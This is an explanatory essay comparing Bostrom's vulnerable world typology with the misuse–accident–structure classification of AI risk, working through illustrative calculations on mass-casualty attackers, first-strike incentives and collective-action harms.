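# The vulnerable world typology and the misuse–accident–structure triad: two classifications of technological risk compared

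## Two ways of sorting dangerous technology

The vulnerable world typology and the misuse–accident–structure triad both classify the dangers of new technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It covers all kinds of technology and has four classes, each a way in which a civilization could ruin itself through its own inventions. The triad covers artificial intelligence (AI) and has three classes: harm from people who misuse an AI system, harm from a system that goes wrong, and harm that arises from the competitive situation in which people build and use such systems. The first two were already widely used in AI policy when the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued for the third in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Both texts have their roots in the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University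 of Oxford.

### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, ranging from moderately harmful to mixed blessings. The overall results have been very good. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes, living standards and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

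A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons do not qualify, although they ruined peoples in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, because those peoples had not invented them. The Easter Islanders and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde are closer cases. By one account, they cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom treats these as local populations and finds no example of a whole civilization destroyed by its own inventions. In this picture, nuclear weapons were a gray ball because the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb is so hard to produce.

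Bostrom admits that the urn is a limited model. If the colour of every ball were a complete surprise, nobody could sensibly steer research away from the dark ones, so he adds textures that give some clue to the colour. He also adds elastic bands that make one ball drag out others, and replaces the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. Readers suggested further changes in the comments under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that announced the working paper. One proposed that each draw changes the colour of the balls still inside, so that a century of medical progress, for instance, has lightened any ball that would cause a man-made pandemic. Another argued that every ball is grey, because people understand the discoveries that lead up to an invention, and law and policing adjust to it. This objection weakens the metaphor more than the hypothesis, because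 the formal statement of the hypothesis doesn't use the urn, and whether law and policing can always adjust in time is the question in dispute.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is Bostrom's claim that if "technological development continues", humanity will at some point acquire "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi ...". Its meaning depends mostly on two terms that Bostrom defines, "semi-anarchic default condition" and "devastation".

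Bostrom calls today's world order the semi-anarchic default condition and identifies three features of it. The first is limited preventive policing, meaning that states cannot monitor people and intervene well enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. The second is limited global governance, meaning that states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them, especially when vital security interests are at stake. The third is a wide range of human motives. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

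Bostrom uses "anarchy" more broadly than scholars of international relations, who usually mean the lack of any authority above states. He also means states' incomplete control over individuals. Well-run states forbid murder and try to prevent it, but people still commit murders. The number of deaths is limited at present, but the same incomplete control would allow far more if individuals had far greater power to destroy.

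One reader of the working paper argued that the escape clause makes no difference, because no person or group has any prospect of ending the semi-anarchic condition. Everyone left outside a growing centre of power, on this argument, would feel threatened and attack it. If that is right, the hypothesis is bleaker but no less likely to be true. Bostrom says little about the difficulties of leaving the semi-anarchic condition and almost nothing about the possible downsides, because he thinks people already know them well. He does insist that the hypothesis does not mean anyone is doomed. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technique, and it can close again when protection becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to use the technique. In the meantime the world can be "stabilized", his word for leaving the semi-anarchic condition in whatever way keeps that vulnerability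 from ending in catastrophe.

Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. A death toll of 15 per cent would be more than a billion people today. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

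Both figures represent terrible losses that fall well short of extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but sets it aside because he wants to know whether staying in the present world order would be bad enough to outweigh the reasonable objections to leaving it. Leaving it could involve intense surveillance or something like a world government, and someone who hates both might still accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust that some people survive. He therefore sets the threshold where a sensible person might change their mind about surveillance and sovereignty, though a reader with other values could reasonably set it elsewhere.

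Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The typology doesn't depend on the answer, because someone who believes the urn holds no black ball can still ask what kinds of black ball there could have been.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses "technology" in an unusually broad sense that includes machines, scientific ideas, institutional designs, ways of organizing people, ideologies and memes. A black ball therefore need not be a weapon, or even a physical object. One of Bostrom's speculative examples is a financial mechanism, built on cryptography, that would let criminal enterprises grow much larger than they can now.

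### The four types

Within this frame Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The phrases in brackets below are plain-language glosses.

- Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a vulnerability (powerful actors): powerful actors are able to cause devastating harm and face incentives to do so.
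- Type-2b vulnerability (many small harms): a great many actors face incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 vulnerability (hidden danger): a technology carries a risk that nobody has seen, so that even well-coordinated users would devastate civilization inadvertently.

Bostrom nicknames the four types of vulnerability after thought experiments: "easy nukes", "safe first strike", "worse global warming" and "surprising strangelets". The last refers to an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. All four scenarios are counterfactual or very improbable. He takes cases where a fact of nature turned out to be favorable and asks what would have happened if it had not.

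### Misuse, accident and structure

In early 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people usually discussed the dangers of AI by dividing them into misuse risks and accident risks. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Their examples are fake video and audio made for political disruption, and drones that could find their own targets and serve as flying bombs. Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from bad actors, while people worried about accidents worked on systems whose behaviour humans can understand and which do not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

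They object that both categories, misuse and accident, consider only the last step in a causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are many more places to intervene.

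Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective to the categories of misuse and accident. It covers how AI and its often competitive surroundings shape each other, which may put even careful, well-meaning actors under pressure to do risky things. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They argue that in many situations, changing the behaviour of any one person or system would barely change the level of risk.

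Calling the result a triad simplifies it a little. The essay presents structure as a perspective to "complement" the other two, and points out that a harm that looks like an accident may have structural causes, so the three can overlap. Later writers have often treated structure as a separate category. *Risk Areas*, the summary site for a later report on the safety of artificial general intelligence, lists structural risks next to misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and defines them as harms for which no single agent is at fault. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws on the essay, still describes accident and misuse as the terms people often use, and repeats that they miss a great deal. The post also narrows misuse to use for a malicious purpose. Under the essay's broader wording, a firm that deploys a system unethically for profit, without wishing anyone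 harm, could count as misusing it.

### A shared setting

Bostrom's paper circulated for about a year before the journal *Global Policy* published it in November 2019. His website carries *弱势世界假设* (2018), a Chinese translation of version 3.15 of the working paper. The economist Robin Hanson had replied to the argument on his own blog by 19 November 2018, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). The forum post that announced the working paper quotes the hypothesis and the four definitions, which match the journal version word for word. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay appeared between the two versions, on 11 February 2019, in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

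Bostrom, Dafoe and Zwetsloot were colleagues. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which included the Center for the Governance of AI. Dafoe directed that centre, and Zwetsloot was a research affiliate there while finishing a doctorate at Yale. Dafoe and Zwetsloot thank the institute for its support in their essay. Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn and Ben Garfinkel appear in the acknowledgements of both texts. Bostrom also thanks Dafoe, including in the 2018 version of his paper, so Dafoe had at least discussed the typology with him before the essay came out.

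Bostrom cites nothing by Zwetsloot or Dafoe, and they never mention Bostrom or a vulnerable world in their essay. Both texts recommend using a period of relative calm to build international institutions, and both cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as proof that states sometimes succeed in doing so. But none of the three authors says how Bostrom's four types correspond to misuse, accident and structure, so any matching has to start from the definitions.

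### What each scheme classifies

Bostrom classifies conditions of the world in which catastrophe is the default outcome, given a certain technology and the way people govern the world now. His four types are different ways this can be true. The triad classifies harms of any size by their source, which may be someone's intent, a system's failure or the incentives of the situation.

The two classifications differ most visibly in the scale of harm they cover. In a footnote, Bostrom calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same set of questions to nuclear war and to a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone.

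A vulnerability can also exist before anyone has come to harm, and it depends on how people govern the world. If states could stop every would-be mass murderer, a technique that had opened a Type-1 vulnerability would no longer make devastation likely, though it would be just as deadly. Misuse doesn't depend on governance in this way. A poisoning is a misuse of chemistry under any government, and better policing only makes it rarer. Structural risk does partly depend on governance, because laws and institutions belong to the structure, and changing them can remove the pressure that made the risk structural.

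Bostrom writes about all technology, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is about AI. The triad can still be tested on nuclear weapons or pathogens, because nothing in its three definitions is specific to AI. The essay's own first illustration of structure is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables, on one prominent but contested reading, pushed governments into rapid mobilization. Applying the triad to other technologies is a small step beyond what Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out to do.

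The two classifications differ partly because they have different purposes. Bostrom asks which powers of policing and global governance a civilization would need to keep inventing safely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were addressing people drawing up AI policy in 2019. They wanted social scientists and historians to work on it alongside engineers, and more attention to shared norms and institutions.

The two schemes therefore answer different questions, and a single event can be classified under both. If a terrorist releases an engineered virus, the triad counts the release as misuse, regardless of who else could have done it or how many people die. In Bostrom's typology, the release points to a Type-1 vulnerability only if the technology is so deadly and so widely accessible that someone in the apocalyptic residual was almost certain to use it to devastating effect. If only a handful of specialists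 could have made the virus and the outbreak kills two thousand people, the release is still misuse under the triad but doesn't fit any type in Bostrom's typology.

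## Destruction made easy, compared with misuse

Bostrom explains Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction) with "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anybody can build a nuclear bomb. In real history, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933, on a walk he took after reading, to his annoyance, that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". In the alternative history, a bomb needs no scarce plutonium or uranium, only a battery, a metal object and some glass in the right arrangement.

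Szilard's first problem in this version is persuading his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the idea. Suppose he wins over Albert Einstein and then President Roosevelt, as the real Szilard did, and Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would guess right. Even if none of them talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could try to control the ingredients instead, by banning glass and seizing batteries. By then, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, and the authorities would be executing people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight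 civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once the survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

The energy in a bomb is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that the same amount of electricity would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. Modern weapons can cost even less. The B83, an American thermonuclear bomb, cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. So energy isn't what made the first bombs so expensive, and an easier route to a bomb wouldn't have to overcome a high energy price, though no such route is known.

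### Ease traded against destructiveness

A Type-1 vulnerability requires a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The definition sets no fixed threshold for either property, so a technology that does more harm per use can qualify even if it is harder to use.

Bostrom shows the trade-off with three variations. In "very easy nukes", even an unskilled person can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which definitely qualifies. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. That might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. "Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five semi-skilled people a year, but they make a biological agent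 that kills billions from a single release. That qualifies, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

In "easy nukes", one person could hardly build hundreds of bombs and smuggle them into hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people acting independently, each attacking one city they hated, would have the same effect. Bostrom thinks a random person has some small chance of being willing to do this, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, so a large population would probably include some who would. He compares such people with today's malicious hackers, who act from similar motives, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

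This list of motives stretches the definition of the apocalyptic residual. An extortionist who destroys a city for money doesn't want civilization to end, and neither does someone taking revenge on an old employer. They belong to the residual only in the sense that their acts together bring civilization down. For technologies that destroy one city at a time, then, the residual includes everyone who would destroy a city, a larger group than those who want to destroy the world.

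### The arithmetic of the residual

Bostrom makes this argument in words, but it can also be expressed mathematically. Let N be the number of people able to use the technology, r the share of them who are willing, and s the share of willing people who succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is Nrs. If people act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − rs)^N, which is close to e^(−Nrs) when rs is small. The chance of at least one successful attack is then about 1 − e^(−Nrs).

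Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat of punishment. In the table, this share, r, is exactly one in a million, and the assumption that one willing person in five succeeds is purely illustrative.

| People able (N) | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance if half as many are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 | 18% | 10% |
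| 10 million | 2 | 86% | 63% |
| 100 million | 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The harm done by a given number of attacks depends on the weapon. Two bombs of a few kilotons, each weaker than the one dropped on Hiroshima, would cause two local disasters, while a single release of the bio-doom agent would be enough to devastate civilization.

Ordinary city-destroying bombs would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation only if far more people could make them. Suppose about six billion people, roughly everyone over fifteen, could make one. At the same rates, 6,000 would be willing and 1,200 would succeed. If each successful attack killed a million people, 1.2 billion would die, which is about 15 per cent of the world's population and so right at the threshold. If only 60 million people could make the bomb, about twelve attacks would kill 12 million people, which would be unprecedented in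 peacetime terrorism but far below the threshold.

Real attackers wouldn't act independently. After one city was destroyed, many more people would think of doing the same, which would raise r, while governments would crack down, which would lower s. The chance also depends on time. If r is the share of people who try each year, a million able people over ten years produce the same 86 per cent chance as ten million in one year. Analysts of terrorism use similar quantities. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) models expected harm from catastrophic terrorism partly through how often non-state groups attempt such attacks and how likely an attempt is to succeed.

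The formula also assumes that people act alone, but many plots need a team. If one person in a million is willing, the chance that five strangers picked at random are all willing is one in 10^30, so such a team can only form by recruitment. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, find this somewhat reassuring. They agree with Bostrom that among eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they think an individual would find this much harder than a group would. The members of a group must usually share an ideology that calls for extermination, and few ideologies do. For "moderately easy bio-doom", then, the relevant number is how many such groups exist. As evidence that some do, Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

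### Why halving the residual helps so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be, or how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with it. He suggests treating each power of ten in destructiveness as about equally likely, so a technology that lets an average person kill a million people may be about as likely as one that lets them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. Killing 15 per cent of the world's population with these technologies would take roughly 1,200, 120, 12, two and one successful users respectively.

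Bostrom doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose the number of attackers needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over m powers of ten, and today's residual is just large enough for the most demanding technology. Halving the residual moves it down the scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of a power of ten. Technologies that need more than half of today's residual would then no longer be devastating, and they make up 0.30/m of the total. The risk therefore falls by 10 percentage points if m = 3 and by 5 if m = 6. The percentage reduction is nearly the same, because a Type-1 technology by definition makes devastation extremely likely, so the risk starts close to 100 per cent. Removing nine-tenths of the residual would remove 1/m of the risk, or only a third if m = 3.

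The estimate depends on the even spread, which Bostrom calls only "arguably" right. If most dangerous technologies needed about as many attackers as the world now contains, halving the residual would reduce the risk much more.

It would also do more while few people are able to use the technology. In the table's first row, where a million people can use it, halving the willing share cuts the chance of an attack from 18 to 10 per cent. Bostrom similarly argues that in the first years after a discovery, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it. Closer screening of applicants for those jobs could then noticeably reduce the risk and allow time for a more lasting solution.

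### Misuse that is not Type-1

Every bombing in "easy nukes" is also misuse, but not all misuse is destruction of this kind, even on a narrow definition. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. Its examples include automated fraud, nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes, and the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghurs.

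Many people could attempt a fraud using a deepfake of a company's finance director, and far more than one in a million are willing, but each success does too little harm. World output is over $100 trillion a year. Even if stolen money counted as lost output, halving world output would take about 50 million frauds of a million dollars each, every year for more than a decade.

A state that attacks another or persecutes its own people may do enormous harm, but few actors are able to do this. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million actors capable of a nuclear first strike would choose to launch one, it wouldn't be alarming for a handful of actors to have that capability. He would worry instead about an incentive that pushes ordinary leaders towards attacking, which he classifies as Type-2a (powerful actors). On a strict reading, a ruler who devastated the world out of private hatred, with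 nothing to gain, would fit neither Type-1 (destruction made easy) nor Type-2a, though this would clearly be misuse.

Type-1 therefore requires both bad intent and wide access, though more of one can make up for less of the other. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In world A, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of world-destroying weapon. In world B, there is one such weapon and a quarter of the people have access to it. Judged by technology alone, B is clearly safer, but the article argues that the people matter at least as much. By the formula, if one use is enough to end the world and attempts succeed equally often, A is safer than B only if its citizens are less than roughly a quarter as likely to try.

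The remedies differ as well. Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into steps called the Misuse Chain. Somebody acquires the necessary capabilities and uses them, the use causes harm, and society responds. Society can restrict access at the start, limit the damage in the middle or punish the culprit at the end. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting access may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. "Easy nukes" is an extreme case of this, because the government would have to restrict glass and electricity. Punishment doesn't work either, because the residual would act even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

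Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the misuse perspective focuses on a single malicious person and how somebody might change that person's motives, incentives or access. If 1,200 people are each about to destroy a city, stopping one of them saves one city but barely affects the outcome for civilization. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, that makes the problem structural, and one question they ask about structure is whether a technology produces dual-use capabilities that could "easily diffuse". The triad therefore splits what Bostrom puts in one type. Each attack is misuse, and the spread of the power to attack is structural. None of the three authors draws this connection.

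### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson notes that many people in technology were saying in 2018 that the world was becoming more vulnerable because guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

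This is good evidence against a steady slide towards Type-1, but much weaker evidence against the sudden jump that Bostrom describes. In the "easy nukes" history, a chart of how much one person could destroy would have shown nothing unusual in 1932. The cost measure also leaves out theft. As a reader pointed out under Hanson's post, a thief doesn't pay what the weapon cost to build. The post dates from 2018, before AI systems could give an attacker much technical help.

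A sceptic could go further and argue that if there were an easy way to cause mass destruction, someone would have found it or it would have occurred naturally by now. Nielsen answers that natural processes produce arrangements of matter at random and, even over billions of years, produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A person who understands the science can search directly for dangerous arrangements. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is practically unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. They could then set the sand alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the magnesium would keep burning by breaking down the carbon dioxide. Nielsen doesn't claim that Earth is like this. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis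 with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, and he sees a range of positions between the two. Hanson's missing trend is a reason to lean towards the friendly end, though a weak one if black balls come without warning.

Hanson also worries about policy. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks extreme, unlikely scenarios may be just as poor a guide to how much government the world should have. In other extreme scenarios, more government causes the disaster, and it may be very hard to weigh the two kinds against each other. This is a fair objection to building a surveillance state because of "easy nukes", but it doesn't affect the definition of Type-1.

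### Who is in the residual, and how many

Some people have sought mass death. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe apocalyptic cults such as Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to set off a final war, and radical environmentalists who wanted humanity gone for the sake of other species. A group called RISE planned to kill off the human race and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss a philosophical motive, the view that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end all human suffering, though they know of no violent group that has adopted it. They conclude that apocalyptic groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. This is consistent with Bostrom's account, since he would expect the apocalyptic residual to fail as long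 as destruction stays hard.

These cases show that the residual isn't empty, but a rate can't be calculated from them. Police figures offer a crude check. The director of the FBI told US lawmakers in September 2026 that the agency had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks in the country over 18 months, according to *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. That is about three people per million Americans. In November the bureau had more than 1,474 open investigations into what it calls nihilistic violent extremism, about 85 per cent more than earlier in the year, according to IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026). An open investigation doesn't necessarily involve an attack or lead to a conviction.

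Both figures probably overstate the number who would destroy a city, since most terrorists don't seek death on that scale. But they leave out people the FBI never noticed, and people who have no interest in a knife or a pipe bomb but might use a more destructive weapon if that were easy. One in a million looks like a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured the actual rate.

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the residual as fixed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he says it is no more constant than the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and that the useful question is which experiences put people into the residual. He argues that totalitarian rule and ideology create a significant share of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat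 her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is surveillance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance turns totalitarian, drives more people into the residual, and so makes the world more vulnerable. He accepts that something like the Panopticon may still be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

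A novel is weak evidence about real extremists, and this one has a second villain, an American billionaire motivated by radical ecology. Most of the groups that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe were motivated by religion or environmentalism, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy. The circle is still plausible, and the formula shows how strong it would have to be to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance cut the success rate to a tenth and doubled the number of willing people, then with ten million able people the expected number of attacks would fall from 2 to 0.4, and the chance of at least one would fall from 86 to 33 per cent. If surveillance only halved the success rate while doubling the number of willing people, the expected number of attacks would not change.

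Ćirković's alternative is to shrink the residual by resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. Bostrom's logarithmic estimate suggests this would help only modestly, and Ćirković says mainly that it would gain time. But he also suspects that even a Type-1 technology would in practice need some minimum number of people working together. If so, the cases where one person is enough drop out, which narrows the range of possible numbers, and halving the residual helps more. With a minimum of ten attackers instead of one, for instance, a range of three powers of ten becomes two, and the gain from halving rises from 10 to 15 percentage points.

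## Incentives to cause harm, compared with structural risk

Even in a world without extremists, two frightened governments could start a nuclear war, and billions of people could overheat the planet by each contributing a little, without anyone wanting the result. Bostrom calls these Type-2 vulnerabilities and divides them into Type-2a, in which powerful actors cause the devastation, and Type-2b, in which many actors each cause a small harm. The nearest class in the triad is structural risk.

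### A safe first strike

Bostrom illustrates Type-2a with "safe first strike", another alternative history. Nuclear weapons are as hard to make as in reality, so only large, advanced states have them. But somebody invents an easy way to track the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, normally the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Warheads are also more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area, and launches are so hard to detect that a state can't fire back before the enemy's missiles land. Neither side can then count on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Whichever side strikes first survives more or less unharmed, or at least expects to, and destroys the other. Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily set off a rush to war.

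In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) tried to model how two rational players could become victims of their expectations of each other. His later book on strategy (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but they may still shoot, because each may think the other is about to fire in self-defence.

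A simple game shows how much the decision to strike depends on secure retaliation. Two states each choose whether to wait or strike. The numbers below, invented for illustration, measure how bad each outcome is for the state that is choosing, with peace as zero.

| Outcome | Without secure retaliation | With secure retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes and the other waits | −10 | −90 |
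| It waits and the other strikes | −100 | −100 |
| Both strike | −60 | −95 |
| Striking is better if the other's chance of striking exceeds | 20% | about 95% |

Let q be the chance that the other side strikes. Without secure retaliation, waiting is worth −100q on average. Striking is worth −10(1 − q) − 60q, or −10 − 50q, so it is better than waiting when 50q is more than 10, or q is above 0.2. With secure retaliation, striking is worth −90 − 5q, so it is better than waiting only when 95q is more than 90, or q is above about 0.95.

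In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg used the same comparison and called the threshold the "critical risk". It equals A/(A + B), where A is what a state loses by striking a side that would have waited, and B is what it saves by striking a side that was going to strike. In the table, A is 10 and B is 40 without secure retaliation, and A is 90 and B is 5 with it. Ellsberg worried about low thresholds because every warning system produces doubtful signals, and a government with a low critical risk could rationally strike in response to even a very ambiguous one.

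Ellsberg recommended weapons that survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. He also showed that adding weapons can backfire. If a state installs powerful missiles that are easy to destroy, its rival has more to fear from waiting and almost as much to gain from striking first. If the loss in the first column from waiting while the other state strikes rises from 100 to 140, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

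Neither state in this game wants war, and each would wait if it were sure that the other would. In his basic model, Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. Both sides accept that chance and wait if it is below a threshold, and both attack if it is above. This change is more abrupt than in the intuitive idea he was examining, that small fears feed on each other until they become large ones. With the first column's numbers, a 15 per cent chance on each side leaves both waiting, while a 25 per cent chance makes striking the better choice whatever the other side intends.

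Real governments don't calculate this neatly, and leaders may dread killing millions even when they expect an attack. That dread would add to the loss from striking and raise the threshold. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the difference between the columns doesn't depend on them. Schelling observes that the Old West revolver, which let either of two men kill the other, was much less stable than a weapon that ensures both will die.

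Bostrom also describes a version in which a new technology makes land or natural resources so much more valuable that a state could gain from a nuclear war of conquest. Some scholars think that conquest has become less profitable in modern economies and that this has helped to keep the peace. In the game, if striking alone brings a gain of 10 instead of a loss of 10, striking is better whatever the other side does, and reassurance no longer helps. Type-2a also covers powerful actors whose actions only risk harming civilization. Bostrom's example is a race to build advanced AI, in which a developer launches an unsafe system to keep its lead.

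### Many small harms

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than in reality, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. He adds that fossil fuels could have been cheaper and more plentiful, clean energy could have been harder to develop, and the gases might have built up for a long time without visible harm before temperatures rose sharply. He concedes that such a sensitive planet probably couldn't have produced a civilization, because the air once held about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. In a less remote version, chlorofluorocarbons, industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat, could have been useful on a much larger scale, with delayed but dramatic effects on the climate.

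No single actor in this scenario has the power to devastate civilization. Bostrom makes the incentive precise with an imaginary action that almost anybody can take. Each person who takes it saves a fraction X of their annual income, but if half the world's people take it, civilization is devastated. Few people would take the action if X were zero, but he guesses that an X of less than 1 per cent might persuade half the world's people to take it.

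The action causes far more loss than gain. Suppose that everybody earns the same, that half of the world's eight billion people take the action, and that together they halve world output. The yearly loss is four billion incomes, or one full income for each person who took the action, while each of them gained only about 1 per cent of an income. Each person still has a selfish reason to act, because they bear only one eight-billionth of the damage they do.

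Bostrom bases his guess about X on how little most people give to global charity. But Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* and found that 69 per cent of the global population would be willing to give 1 per cent of their income to help the climate. If those people also refused to take Bostrom's action at X = 1 per cent, only 31 per cent would take it and civilization would survive.

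Making this promise to an interviewer is much easier than keeping it every year, so the survey probably overstates what people would do. On the other hand, Bostrom admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, which would put the tipping point higher than charitable giving implies. Even so, greater altruism would help only a little. Doubling the tipping point from 1 to 2 per cent would save civilization only if the private benefit lay between those two figures.

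People may also cause harm to stay alive, not only for money. In another of Bostrom's examples, "runaway mob", a mob kills everybody it meets who refuses to join. Each new member makes the mob more dangerous to the next person. Technology could make such mobs easier to form or harder to break up.

### Why ordinary motives matter

Type-1 (easy destruction) needs only a few people with very unusual motives, while Type-2 needs motives that most people share. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If they act independently, each would need about a 23 per cent chance of wanting to use them for there to be a 90 per cent chance that at least one does. The reason to strike therefore has to be one that an ordinary government would find persuasive, such as fear of an attack.

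Many people can contribute to a Type-2b harm, but each does so little that the total is serious only if the incentive appeals to a large part of the population. If only one driver in a million burned petrol, the effect on the climate would be negligible. Bostrom's examples of widely shared incentives are money, status and convenience.

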